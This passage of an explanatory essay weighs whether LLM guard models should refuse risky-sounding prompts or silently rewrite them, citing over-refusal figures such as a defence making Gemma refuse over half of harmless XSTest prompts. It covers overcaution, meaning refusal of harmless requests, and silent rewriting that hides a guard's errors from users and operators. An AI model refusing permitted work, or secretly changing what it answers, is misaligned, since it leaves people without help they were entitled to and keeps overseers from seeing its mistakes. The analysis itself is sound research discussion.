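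Developers can also leave the prompt unchanged. In *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, Han and Lee (2026) train a small model to steer the image away from unsafe content during generation, but this too can change what the user gets.

### Rewriting or refusing

Users who are refused at least know it, and can explain what they meant, complain or go elsewhere. If the system silently rewrites their request, they get an answer to a different question and may not know it. For example, someone asking how to keep their location private from an abusive partner who is a police officer might get general advice about lawful privacy tools and conclude that the assistant has nothing better to offer.

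Silent rewriting can also hide the guard model's mistakes from its operator. Users complain when the model refuses harmless requests, and those refusals are counted in the refusal rate, but neither happens when it rewrites a prompt needlessly. The refusal rate can therefore fall to zero without the model classifying requests any more accurately.

Rewriting is useful because refusals leave many users with harmless requests without any help. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) reports that one defence could make Google's Gemma fully refuse more than half of the harmless prompts in XSTest. Even an imperfect rewrite may get such users most of what they wanted. Rewriting can also help users whose requests mix a reasonable aim with a risky detail, since the assistant can answer the reasonable part.

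*SRD-GUARD* (2026) rewrites a request, checks whether the new version appears riskier, and uses the result to help decide how to handle doubtful cases. In tests with two assistants, it refused 8% and 12% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, while a defence based on analysing the user's intention refused 46% and 38%.

The objection is also weaker if the user sees the rewrite. IntentionReasoner already outputs its reasoning and the rewritten request, so an application could show both to the user and ask whether the rewrite is acceptable. The Princess Mononoke user would spot the mistake. However, showing the reasoning could help a malicious user learn what the guard model flags, so an operator might show only the rewrite.

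Published results show that rewriting can greatly reduce both refusals and unsafe outputs, at least as measured by automatic classifiers, but not whether people with harmless but suspicious-sounding requests get the help they wanted. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* comes closer to measuring this because it examines the assistant's responses and counts partial as well as full refusals. But a complete answer can still address the wrong question. To find out whether it does, researchers would need to show the people who wrote such requests the answers to both the original and rewritten versions, and ask which they prefer, or whether they would rather have had a refusal that explained the problem.
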